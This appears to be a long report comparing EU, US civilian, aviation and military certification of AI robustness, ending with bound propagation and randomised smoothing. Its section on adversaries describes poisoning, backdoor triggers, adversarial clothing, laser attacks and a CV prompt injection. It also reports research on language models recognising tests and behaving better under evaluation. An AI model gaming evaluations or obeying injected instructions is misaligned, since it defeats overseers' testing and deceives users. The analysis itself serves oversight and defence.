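The value of an assessment therefore depends much on whether the notified body knows enough to question a result. Regulation 2026/1744 introduced a list of codes for the kinds of system each body is competent to assess. A body that wanted to assess the door camera would need the code for lifts and could add another for AI that processes images and video. Bodies that already assess products under laws such as the lift directive may also assess the AI in those products, if the authorities have checked the bodies' independence and competence. These bodies must apply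 for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the product rules take effect.

The Act forbids notified bodies from having an economic interest in the systems they assess or advising the companies that make them. But the supplier normally chooses the body and pays its fees, so a body with a reputation for refusing certificates could lose customers to a more lenient one.

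### The unfinished robustness standard

The content of the standards will matter more to most suppliers than the wording of Article 15, because following a cited standard creates a presumption of compliance. In 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the main European standards bodies, for AI standards. The deadline was 30 April 2025, according to Tamponi and colleagues, but by that month the two bodies had told Euronews (2025) that the work would extend into 2026.

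The first standard to appear was EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a fundamental step towards compliance. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. The standard covers how a lift-camera maker should organise its work but not how often the camera may miss a person, so it gives no presumption that the camera meets Article 15.

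Robustness belongs to a separate series, EN 18229, which the drafting committee rearranged during 2026. By December it looked like this:

| Part | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging | Draft went to public enquiry in May 2026 |
| 2 | Transparency | Draft dated January 2027 |
| 3 | Human oversight | Public enquiry ended in October 2026 |
| 4 | Accuracy | Project began on 4 August 2026 |
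| 5 | Robustness | Project began on 4 August 2026 |

Until the rearrangement, Part 2 was titled "Accuracy and robustness". A comment period on that draft closed on 6 January 2026. The Serbian standards institute's entry, *AI trustworthiness framework* (ISS, 2025), places that comment period at stage 20.60, before public enquiry, which begins at stage 40.20. The draft seems never to have reached public enquiry under its old title. By July, Luxembourg's official list, *AI Act and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026), titled Part 2 "Transparency" and included no part on robustness. The German institute's entry for Part 5, *AI trustworthiness framework* (DIN), shows a start date but no draft.

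The old title still causes confusion. DIN lists Part 2 as "Accuracy and robustness", but the abstract is about transparency. AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, highlights Part 2 as a key technical reference in its non-binding guide to robustness. A supplier who followed that advice in 2027 could end up with a standard on a subject other than robustness.

Part 5 may not be ready by the first deadline, December 2027, when the Annex III rules begin to apply. CEN and CENELEC shortened their procedure in October 2025 so that a draft can skip the final vote if the public enquiry goes well, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The Commission agreed to check each draft before the enquiry, ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports. It still reviews the published standard before citing it. Even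 with the faster procedure, EN 18286 took nearly a year from the start of its enquiry to reach the Official Journal. At that pace, a robustness draft would have to enter its enquiry around the start of 2027 to be usable by the December deadline. The drafters can presumably save time by reusing much of the old Part 2. For lifts and other products, the enquiry could start as late as about late summer 2027.

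Two related drafts are further along. prEN 18281, on evaluating computer vision systems, entered public enquiry in March 2026, and the cybersecurity draft followed in May, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*. The first would help the lift maker choose metrics for its camera, but its title and summary concern accuracy.

### Is the law too vague?

Tamponi and colleagues argue that the Act leaves robustness underspecified and that the planned standards may not fix this. They compare two neural networks that classify medical images. One group of researchers tested a network that finds kidney cancer in tissue slides against six kinds of deliberate attack. Another group trained a network to find signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a Chinese hospital, then tested it on American X-rays to see whether it worked on a different population. Both groups measured robustness, but their tests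 had almost nothing in common. If a standard only told suppliers to "test robustness", the maker of the tuberculosis system could pass by running the attacks and never find out that its product fails on American patients.

The European Commission seems to have foreseen this problem. It asked the standards bodies for verifiable technical specifications and, where relevant, specifications tied to particular uses. Where a standard cannot cover every use, the Commission wants it to at least offer a range of technical options. The JRC, the Commission's research service, wants a few general requirements that are still clear enough to apply to specific products. Tamponi and colleagues doubt that one set of requirements can be both general and clear enough. They propose general standards with more detailed ones for each field under them, plus a shared collection of test methods that suppliers could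 add to.

The main reply is that EU product law is meant to work this way. CEN-CENELEC's draft quality management standard, *prEN 18286* (2025), places the AI Act within the New Legislative Framework, the EU's general system for product safety, in which legislators set broad goals and engineers write the details, which they can update without a new law. The lift directive, for example, requires only that motorised doors have a device to prevent crushing. The lift standard EN 81-20 specifies that a light curtain across the doorway must detect an object 50 millimetres wide, and the absence of this figure from the directive isn't considered a safety problem.

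This is a good answer to complaints about the text of Article 15, but it assumes that someone will write the detailed standard, and nobody has finished one for robustness. It also assumes that engineers can write the details down. A tester can check a light curtain by putting a 50-millimetre rod in the doorway. A camera might detect the rod every time and still miss a child in a dark coat against a dark wall, and no short list of test objects would rule out all such cases. Field-specific standards would narrow the problem, since a lift committee could at least list the lighting, clothing and mobility aids found in lobbies.

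The system also gives standards committees much influence over what the law means in practice. The complainant in a European Ombudsman case about how the AI standards are written had asked the Commission about transparency and the range of experts on the committee. If most committee members work for companies that sell door cameras, they may choose a robustness test that existing cameras already pass.

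### Learning assurance in civil aviation

Aviation comes closer to the detailed, field-specific rules that Tamponi and colleagues want. Engineers normally show that aircraft software is safe by tracing each piece of code to a written requirement. This does not work for a neural network that finds runways, because none of its millions of parameters corresponds by itself to the requirement "find the runway". EASA's alternative, learning assurance, is to examine how the developer collected the data and trained the network.

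EASA set out the method in guidance that preceded its formal proposal, EASA's *Concept Paper*. One of its worked examples is a visual landing system that the company Daedalean helped develop. The steps below apply the method to a simplified system of this kind:

1. **Requirements.** Engineers specify what the network must do and its operational design domain, the written range of conditions in which it will work.
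2. **Data.** They collect images from that whole range, check the labels, and separate the training, validation and test sets. If the range includes snow, the images must too.
3. **Training plan.** They choose the type of network, the training method and the measures of success, and record the reasons.
4. **Checks on the trained network.** They measure its performance on the test set, how well that result should carry over to new images, and whether small changes to an image cause large changes in the output. They also test it in adverse conditions.
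5. **Installation.** They convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer and repeat the checks, because conversion can change its behaviour.
6. **Review and integration.** People independent of the original work check the data and training steps again, and the engineers test the network within the whole system.

The fifth step addresses the same problem as the American military's tests of compressed networks. The second step has no exact military counterpart, because the Department of Defense's testers build their own dataset, while EASA relies more on proof that the manufacturer's data are complete. Checking that proof can reveal gaps that a test score would not show. If the images contain only four snowy landings, for example, a score of 100% on those four means very little, and an assessor who has seen the counts can object.

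Learning assurance gives the assessor reasons to believe that the developer left out no important condition, but those reasons are only as good as the developer's list of conditions. It does not prove that the network will find every runway, so the concept paper also includes a separate safety assessment of the whole application. That assessment uses aviation's usual failure probabilities, under which failures with worse consequences must be rarer.

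The manufacturer does most of the conformity assessment. EASA mainly reviews what is new or critical, and it approves some companies to handle routine design matters themselves. The resulting certificate covers the design of the aircraft or equipment, including the neural network, so EASA does not issue a separate certificate for the AI.

In November 2025 EASA turned this approach into a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07. EASA says the new specifications respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, although the Act does not apply to aircraft directly. They cover AI that assists people or works in a team with them, but not more autonomous systems. Halldale's trade press article *Navigating the Runway* calls the proposal the first comprehensive attempt at AI rules for all sectors of aviation.

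Public consultation lasted three months, ending in February 2026. Unmanned Airspace reported that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, which would incorporate the general framework into the rules for each branch of aviation. In July, Regulation 2026/1744 strengthened the legal basis for this. It made more articles of the EU's main aviation law subject to the duty to take the AI Act's requirements into account.

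Until final rules are in place, EASA can apply the concept paper to individual projects by writing the relevant parts into a certification review item, a document that records how a particular design should deal with an unusual feature. A company with a runway camera can therefore start certification now, but it cannot be sure its evidence will satisfy the final rules.

### What US civilian agencies must test

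The United States has no general law like the AI Act, so a hospital run by the Department of Veterans Affairs could not rely on a supplier's declaration of conformity. If the hospital bought a version of the camera that alerts nurses when a patient has fallen, two OMB memoranda from April 2025 would apply. M-25-21 governs the hospital's use of AI, and M-25-22 governs its AI purchases. Neither covers national security systems.

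M-25-21 imposes extra duties on "high-impact" uses, in which the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on matters such as rights, safety or access to services. A hospital can therefore have different duties for the same fall-detection camera in two wards. The use probably qualifies as high-impact if nurses rely on the camera's alerts to know when to come. If they still check every patient every 15 minutes, the hospital could argue that the alert is not a principal basis for their decisions.

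Before deploying a system for a high-impact use, the agency must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world results. Many vendors do not reveal their models or data. In that case, the memorandum tells agencies to use another method, such as sending inputs to the system and observing the outputs, or giving the vendor test data and getting results back. Sending inputs is a fair test if the hospital uses its own images. Giving the images to the vendor is a much weaker test, because the vendor sees the images and reports its own score.

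The agency must also write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not work on the system reviews it, and an official accepts the risk. After deployment, the agency must monitor performance, train staff, provide human oversight and give affected people a way to appeal. It must stop using a system that does not meet these minimum practices. Agencies had until April 2026 to put these practices in place for existing uses.

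The agency's chief AI officer can waive any of the minimum practices for a particular use after finding in writing that compliance would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to OMB, review it every year and publish a summary. The waiver is open to some abuse, because the officer who grants it is usually also responsible for promoting AI in the agency. But publication gives outsiders a chance to object, which the Pentagon's closed review of autonomous weapons does not. Small, time-limited pilots can also skip the minimum practices under certain conditions.

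Because the agency depends on the vendor for much of its evidence, M-25-22 is meant to secure access through the contract. It applies to most purchases put out to tender after September 2025. For a high-impact use, the contract must let the agency regularly monitor and evaluate the system. Other terms protect the agency's data, make it easier to change vendors, and bar the vendor from training commercial models on non-public government data without permission. If the hospital does not ask for test access before signing, it may have to pay for it later or do without.

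This route is closer to military acquisition than to the AI Act, because the organisation that will use the system examines it for its own purpose. The hospital can test the fall detector with its own beds and lighting. But a typical hospital has no test range or professional testing staff, and no independent official comparable to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation reports to Congress on its results.

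### Boeing certifies its own aircraft

All three routes rely heavily on evidence from the maker. The Boeing 737 MAX shows that this reliance can fail even in aviation, which has some of the strictest civilian certification in the world, although the software at fault contained no machine learning.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American aircraft. It has long delegated part of this work to the manufacturers' employees, who act on its behalf while the manufacturer pays them. It delegates work to Boeing because Boeing has far more engineers who understand its aircraft than the FAA does. Around 45 FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 such employees at Boeing. The FAA at first delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

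The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added a system called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically by moving the horizontal tail. Each activation could originally move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing raised this to 2.5 degrees and extended the system to low speeds, where it relied on a single sensor to measure the angle between the wing and the airflow. FAA test pilots knew of the change, but key certification engineers told the inspector general that they did not.

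Boeing also assumed that pilots would recognise and correct a false activation within about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf knew about this, but investigators for the House transportation committee found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA. The sensor failed on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, the pilots could not regain control, and 346 people died.

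The committee partly blamed delegation. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of responding Boeing employees with delegated authority said they had sometimes felt undue pressure. An employee paid by Boeing has good reasons not to report a problem that would delay its most important aircraft.

But independence alone would not have prevented the crashes. Government employees at the FAA set the pilot training requirements, and in 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived them about MCAS. Delegation had also been routine for decades, during which flying became much safer. The FAA's own engineers lacked up-to-date information about the design, and they didn't have enough time or staff to question it.

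This weakness also applies to AI. A notified body is more independent than Boeing's delegates were, because its assessors do not work for the supplier. But it also starts from the supplier's documents, and could approve a system based on documents that accurately describe last year's network rather than the current one. Self-assessment under the AI Act is less independent than the Boeing arrangement, because no public authority has to review the work before sale. The US hospital has no stake in the vendor's profits, but it could know less about the product than a notified body or a self-assessing supplier.

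Congress tightened the rules on delegation in 2020. The FAA must now approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and managers face penalties for interfering with those employees. The FAA must also review critical design features, and the assumptions about how pilots will respond, before it delegates work on them. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume certifying some finished aircraft, but only in alternate weeks. FAA inspectors do the job in the other weeks, which lets the agency compare what the two groups find.

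Neither reform requires a military-style operational test, which might have exposed the problem with MCAS most directly. Such a test would have put ordinary crews in a simulator, triggered the fault without warning, and timed how long they took to respond.

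## What each system assumes about adversaries

Defense and civilian rules both cover deliberate attacks on AI, and they name much the same ones. Manual 5000.101, the Department of Defense manual on testing AI, requires live fire tests to include data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, extraction and "counter-AI techniques". Article 15(5) of the AI Act lists data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. The draft European standard prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, repeats the Act's list and sets out how suppliers should deal with each item.

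| What the attacker does | Example for the camera | Term in the US manual | Term in the EU texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupts the training data | Slips in photographs of crawling people labelled "dog" | Data poisoning | Data poisoning |
| Corrupts a ready-made component | Publishes a free network with a hidden flaw, which the maker builds on | No separate term | Model poisoning |
| Presents a misleading input | Wears the patterned jacket | Evasion | Adversarial example, model evasion |
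| Questions the system to learn about it | Shows the camera many jackets and notes which ones trigger the alarm | Interrogation | Partly covered by confidentiality attacks |
| Copies the network or its data | Steals the file with the network's parameters | Extraction | Confidentiality attack |

The civilian list in prEN 18282 also covers attacks on generative AI, which the manual leaves out. The manual defines extraction as "retrieving specific information or features from data using AI techniques", which sounds more like ordinary data analysis than theft. Experienced testers will know what it means, but a contractor could argue over what the test has to include.

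### Who describes the attacker

How hard an attack is to resist depends partly on the attacker. For example, a teenager with a marker pen and a state laboratory with its own copy of the camera can both attempt evasion. A threat model describes who might attack an AI system and with what knowledge, access and resources. The defense and civilian certification systems assign different people to write it.

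For the armoured patrol vehicle, the threat model comes largely from intelligence agencies. Their analysts describe the weapons and methods an enemy could have when the vehicle enters service, and testers use that description to plan their attacks. Under the manual, the under secretary for intelligence advises the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation on the intelligence that tests need. Soldiers then play the intruders, and government red teams (specialists who imitate attackers) attack the vehicle's computers.

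For the lift door camera, the supplier writes the threat model. prEN 18282 tells the supplier to work through the circumstances of use, vulnerabilities, threats and risks before choosing its defences. The draft has sections on red-team testing and on what testers should assume the attacker knows. However, the red team may be the supplier's own engineers, and no intelligence agency briefs them. The supplier also has a reason to assume a weak attacker, because defending against a strong one costs more. A notified body could object, but most Annex III uses do not involve one.

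Intelligence analysts can count an enemy's tanks from satellite images, but they have much less to observe when a few engineers design jackets on a laptop. The description of the threat may also be classified, so some of the engineers who have to design against that threat may not be allowed to read it.

Neither system simply requires a product to survive attack to pass. Article 15(5) makes resilience a legal condition of sale, but only to a level appropriate to the circumstances and risks. prEN 18282 does not guarantee protection against all attacks, and it lets a supplier replace a defence that is not reasonably attainable with another if the supplier justifies the choice in its documentation. The American system requires attacks only in live fire tests. Their results do not bind the official who decides on fielding, and the tests would probably not apply to the depot's fence cameras. For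 those cameras, the manual mentions adversarial attacks mainly as something that tests of the model "may" include.

Congress may tighten this through a defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026. The bill would make the Director's office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons and military AI work "against adaptive adversaries", according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

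### What a failure rate shows about an attacker

Suppose the depot camera misses the person in 1% of images. Someone who walks past once, without thinking about the camera, has a 1% chance of going unnoticed. An attacker who can try 100 independent images and keep whichever one works has a much better chance. The camera gets any one image right with probability 0.99, and all 100 right with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. The attacker therefore finds at least one failure with probability

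**1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%**

For a failure rate *p* and *n* independent tries, the formula is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Failure rate | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If the maker cuts the failure rate to a tenth of what it was, the attacker needs about ten times as many tries for the same chance of success. That is a serious obstacle if each try means crawling up to a real fence, where the camera will catch the intruder 99 times out of 100. But if the attacker has a copy of the network on a computer that checks 100 images a second, even 10,000 tries take less than two minutes. Interrogation and extraction are dangerous mainly because they let an attacker practise without getting caught.

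The attacker can also reuse a successful attack. If one printed pattern reliably hides its wearer, the camera misses nearly everyone who wears it, while it still misses only 1% of other people. The ordinary failure rate is an average, so it is a poor measure of how the camera performs against an opponent who searches for the worst case.

The 63% assumes that the tries are independent and random, and neither is quite realistic. If all the camera's failures happen in fog, 100 jackets on a clear night may all fail. On the other hand, few attackers would search at random. Someone who has the network's parameters can calculate the best pattern directly, and someone who sees only the camera's confidence scores can start with the jacket that lowered the score most and improve on it. (Mathematical proofs can rule out failures for some small, precisely defined changes, however long the attacker searches.)

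### An enemy force

An enemy army can usually practise attacking a system before facing it in the field. It might capture a patrol vehicle or buy the same commercial camera, and it can keep engineers working on attacks for years.

The patterned jacket has a real precedent. In 2020 Kaidi Xu and colleagues designed a T-shirt to hide its wearer from YOLOv2, a widely used detection network. They modelled how cloth wrinkles as a person moves, so that the pattern would still work on someone walking. The shirt hid its wearer in 74% of frames in simulation and 57% of frames in real video. At that second rate, the army's camera would still detect the intruder in 43% of frames, and whether the alarm sounds would depend on how the software combines the frames.

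Other attacks are invisible to people. Takami Sato and colleagues (2024) shone infrared lasers at traffic signs and recorded the reflections with four infrared-sensitive cameras. They tested two common types of sign-recognition network and adjusted the laser using only the networks' outputs. The networks misread the signs in up to 100% of stationary indoor trials and in at least 80.5% of outdoor trials from a moving vehicle. An alert crew offers little protection against such an attack because the sign looks normal to them. Many night-vision security cameras also rely on infrared light, so a similar attack on the depot is plausible, though the experiment did not test one.

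Soldiers who play the enemy in an operational test can only approximate a real one. They may have two weeks, and they use methods the test team has thought of. If none of them gets past the camera in 40 attempts, the army has learned only that those soldiers could not beat the camera with those methods. The test is more informative if the soldiers see each night's results and can change their approach, as a real enemy would.

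### A criminal or a misuser

The railway's attackers have less money than a military's and usually have different aims. A vandal might stand a cardboard figure on the track to make a train brake. Braking when in doubt is a good response to fog, but it also gives anyone who can fool the camera a way to stop trains. A railway that tests only for accidents would count the braking as a success.

Civilian products are also easy to practise attacks on because anyone can buy one, and an attack that works on one unit may work on every unit sold. Ningfei Wang and colleagues (2025) tested attacks on the sign-recognition systems in cars on sale, whereas earlier researchers had mostly tested theirs on academic neural networks. Some attacks succeeded 100% of the time against particular functions, but most did not carry over from one system to another, and the overall success rate was much lower than the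 earlier work suggested.

One likely reason is that many cars keep a recognised stop sign in memory until they have passed its location. An attacker who wants to hide a sign therefore has to fool the camera during the whole approach, while one who wants the car to react to a false sign may need to fool it only for a moment. A supplier who tested only attempts to hide signs could conclude that the memory made the car safer, and miss that it makes false-sign attacks easier.

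Some attackers use a system the same way other people do. Suppose an employer uses a language model to rank job applicants, and one applicant adds white text to their CV telling the model to rank them first. prEN 18282 calls this indirect prompt injection because the instruction arrives inside a document. The draft concentrates on "unauthorized third parties", so it fits the applicant better than a recruiter who tells the model to reject everyone over 50. The recruiter is an authorised user, whose behaviour falls mainly under the Act's separate rules on risk management and foreseeable misuse.

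### The supplier

The EU texts treat the supplier as the defender, while the White House memorandum of June 2026 also treats it as a possible attacker. Under the memorandum, no "commercial entity or adversary" may have the capability to block, disable or degrade an AI system that American troops depend on, or to change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must secure this through contracts or other means. They must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year.

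A maker can break this rule without doing anything hostile. If the depot camera must contact the maker's licence server every month to keep working, the maker is able to disable it. The memorandum is less clear about an off switch that the maker would use only with permission. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), suggests that such a switch might be acceptable, because it describes the rule as a ban on disabling systems "without prior approval".

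Under Article 20 of the AI Act, a supplier that learns its system does not comply must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. A remote off switch on a door camera could protect passengers from a dangerous fault, but the same switch on a military patrol vehicle could leave the crew blind during an attack. A maker that sells to both civilian and military buyers may therefore need two versions.

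Flaws that suppliers plant deliberately are also hard to find by testing, because suppliers know where to hide them. Suppose a supplier trained the camera to ignore anyone carrying a certain symbol, which appears in only one in a billion ordinary images. A million random test images would have about a 0.1% chance of including the symbol, but an intruder who knew about it could carry it and get past the camera on the first try.

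### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The fear of suppliers became a public dispute in 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how it began. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, on terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

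On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. The law that Hegseth cited in March defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted ..." a national security system.

The Pentagon mainly argued that it could not depend on a supplier that might interfere. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during operations, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also said the company wanted a role in approving operations, and later said it had offered to consider exceptions to its limits if the department called in real time. In court, the government's lawyer stressed trust and the "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government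 doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the Pentagon more broadly, arguing that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses of a mission-critical system creates operational uncertainty.

Anthropic replied that the limits reflected what its testing showed Claude could do reliably, and that it had no means of sabotage. According to evidence the government did not rebut, a deployed Claude model does not change on its own, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see the department's prompts. A new version goes into use only after the department and outside cloud companies have tested it. Anthropic had also offered to help the department move to another supplier. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that the company's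 lawyer argued the government was free not to buy Claude if it did not meet the government's needs.

The courts have disagreed so far. On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. By then the government had conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

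On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, considering a different statute, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. The majority wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The dissenting judge replied that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

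The two sides were partly arguing about different threats. Anthropic's evidence addresses the fear that the company could switch off a model already in use well, but it is weaker against the fear that the next version will refuse certain tasks, because Anthropic trains every version.

Testing can address part of that second fear. If a new model refuses a whole category of military work, testers will notice as soon as they give it that work. Refusals also happen without hostile intent. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government to resolve the problem. A narrow, deliberately hidden change would be much harder to find, whichever supplier the model came from, including those that accept all of the Pentagon's terms.

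The June memorandum settles only some of this. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right* includes separate assessments by Nguyen, a former AI official at the National Security Agency, and Horowitz, a former Pentagon official. Nguyen thinks the memorandum establishes that the government controls a deployed system, but leaves open whether the company, the president, the courts or Congress decides what the system may lawfully do. Horowitz asks how the United States benefits from losing the technology of a leading AI company.

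### The system under test

A system can also pass a test by behaving differently during it. The best-known example is Volkswagen's diesel cars. Regulators measured emissions in a laboratory by running each car on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen equipped about 11 million cars with software that could recognise this test, partly from how little the steering wheel moved. The software turned the emission controls fully on during the test and turned them down on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides.

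Repeating the official test would only have produced more passes. Researchers at West Virginia University found the problem in 2014 by driving three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments attached. One Volkswagen's emissions were 15 to 35 times the limit, and another's were 5 to 20 times the limit. American regulators made the cheating public in September 2015.

Since September 2017, the European Union has required new car models to pass a road test with portable instruments as well as the laboratory test. The road results are less repeatable, because traffic and weather vary and portable instruments are less precise. The rules therefore first allowed 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, and later 1.43 times. Regulators gave up some precision to get a test that a car's software could not detect so easily. The same trade-off applies to AI standards, because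 a fixed, published robustness test treats every supplier equally but also lets suppliers prepare for exactly what it covers.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote the cheating software, so the adversary was the supplier. An AI model might learn to distinguish tests from real use without anyone intending it. This is unlikely to matter much for the depot camera, whose network only marks people in images. It is a bigger concern for large language models, because their training data includes text about AI testing and they can detect details that make a scenario look artificial.

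Recent research suggests that leading language models can tell test conversations from real ones much better than chance, and some write in their reasoning that they are probably being tested. Models also tend to behave better when they treat a situation as a test. In some experiments, researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to this recognition, and the models misbehaved more often. These findings make good test results harder to interpret, because a safe model and one that behaves well only in tests can get the same score. They don't prove that the models intend to deceive their testers, since many test scenarios are obviously artificial.

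One partial remedy is to build tests from real requests, which gives the model fewer signs that it is being tested. Another is to compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in use, as the researchers in West Virginia did with cars. For Claude on the Pentagon's own systems, the Pentagon would have to make this comparison, because it requires records of real use and Anthropic cannot see the prompts.

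## What mathematical robustness certificates prove

A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once if someone can describe them precisely, whereas testers of an intruder detector cannot try every jacket an intruder might wear. Machine-learning researchers call such a proof a certificate and the network "certifiably robust". No authority has to approve the proof, and a supplier with thousands of these certificates could still fail a notified body's assessment.

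Most of the proofs concern local robustness. Let *f* be the network, *x* an image and ε a small distance. The network is locally robust at *x* if

***f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*) for every *x′* within distance ε of *x***

Distance often means the largest change to any single pixel. With ε = 2/255, each pixel can independently become brighter or darker by up to two of its 255 steps. If the network classifies the original image correctly, the proof shows that no combination of these changes can make it misclassify the image.

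A locally robust decision can still be wrong. A broken camera that reports "nobody" for every image is locally robust everywhere. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the proof succeeds.

### Bound propagation by hand

Suppose a tiny network takes two inputs, *a* and *b*, computes the score 2*a* − *b*, and reports a person when the score is positive. At *a* = *b* = 1 the score is 1. If each input can change by up to 0.1, the score is lowest when *a* is small and *b* is large:

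- lowest score: 2 × 0.9 − 1.1 = 0.7
- highest score: 2 × 1.1 − 0.9 = 1.3

Every possible score is positive, which certifies the decision. If each input can change by up to 0.4, the lowest score is 2 × 0.6 − 1.4 = −0.2, so there is no certificate. In general, if each input can change by up to ε, the lowest score is 1 − 3ε, so the proof works for any ε below one third.

Bound propagation repeats this arithmetic through a whole network, covering every image within the distance in one pass. It turns the pixel ranges into ranges for the first layer, uses those to get ranges for the second layer, and continues to the final score.

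The ranges become too wide because the method doesn't track how the values in a layer depend on each other. Suppose *a* and *b* are now values inside the network that both copy a single pixel *x*. The score 2*a* − *b* then equals *x*. If *x* lies between 0.6 and 1.4, the true lowest score is 0.6. But the calculation still combines *a* = 0.6 with *b* = 1.4, which can't happen together, and gives −0.2 again. So the proof fails even though the network is robust. In a deep network, each layer adds more of these impossible combinations.

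Branch-and-bound fixes this by splitting the problem into cases:

| Range of *x* | Lowest score by bound propagation |
|---|---|
| 0.6 to 1.4 | 2 × 0.6 − 1.4 = −0.2 |
| 0.6 to 1.0 | 2 × 0.6 − 1.0 = 0.2 |
| 1.0 to 1.4 | 2 × 1.0 − 1.4 = 0.6 |

Both halves have positive scores, which certifies the whole range. For larger networks, tools often split on the neurons instead. A common type of neuron outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through, so a tool can treat "off" and "on" as separate cases. Twenty neurons that might each be on or off could produce about a million cases, which is why a proof can take seconds for one image and days for another.

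### Randomised smoothing

Bound propagation requires the network's parameters and scales poorly to very large networks, whereas randomised smoothing requires only running the network. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave the method its standard form, after other researchers had proved weaker guarantees.

The method makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. Let σ be the strength of the noise and *p* the probability that the network gives that answer for a noisy copy. If there are two possible answers, no change shorter than the following radius can alter the result:

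**R = σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*)**

Here Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is about 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16.

The proof works because a small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds overlap. Cohen and colleagues worked out which network, among all those with the same *p*, would lose the most votes when the cloud moves. Even for that network, the original answer keeps a share of Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/σ) after a change of length *d*. In the example, the original answer keeps at least 63% of the votes after a change of length 1, and the guaranteed share falls to 50% at length 1.16.

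This radius is a straight-line distance calculated over all pixels together, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1. A change of length 1 could turn one black pixel white, or alter 1,000 pixels by 8 of the 255 brightness steps each. Even a radius of 1.16, spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, changes each colour value by less than one step.

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They chose the best noise level for each radius:

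| Radius | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of the same classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised the first figure to 71% by using an image-generating model to remove the noise before classification.

A smoothing certificate has a small chance of being wrong, which testers choose in advance, because they can only estimate *p* from a sample of noisy copies. The certificate also covers the voting procedure, not the original network, so it would no longer apply if the maker switched the voting off to save power. With voting on, the patrol vehicle's computer would have to run the network 25,000 times a second to classify 1,000 copies of each frame at 25 frames a second.

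### What the tools can prove in 2026

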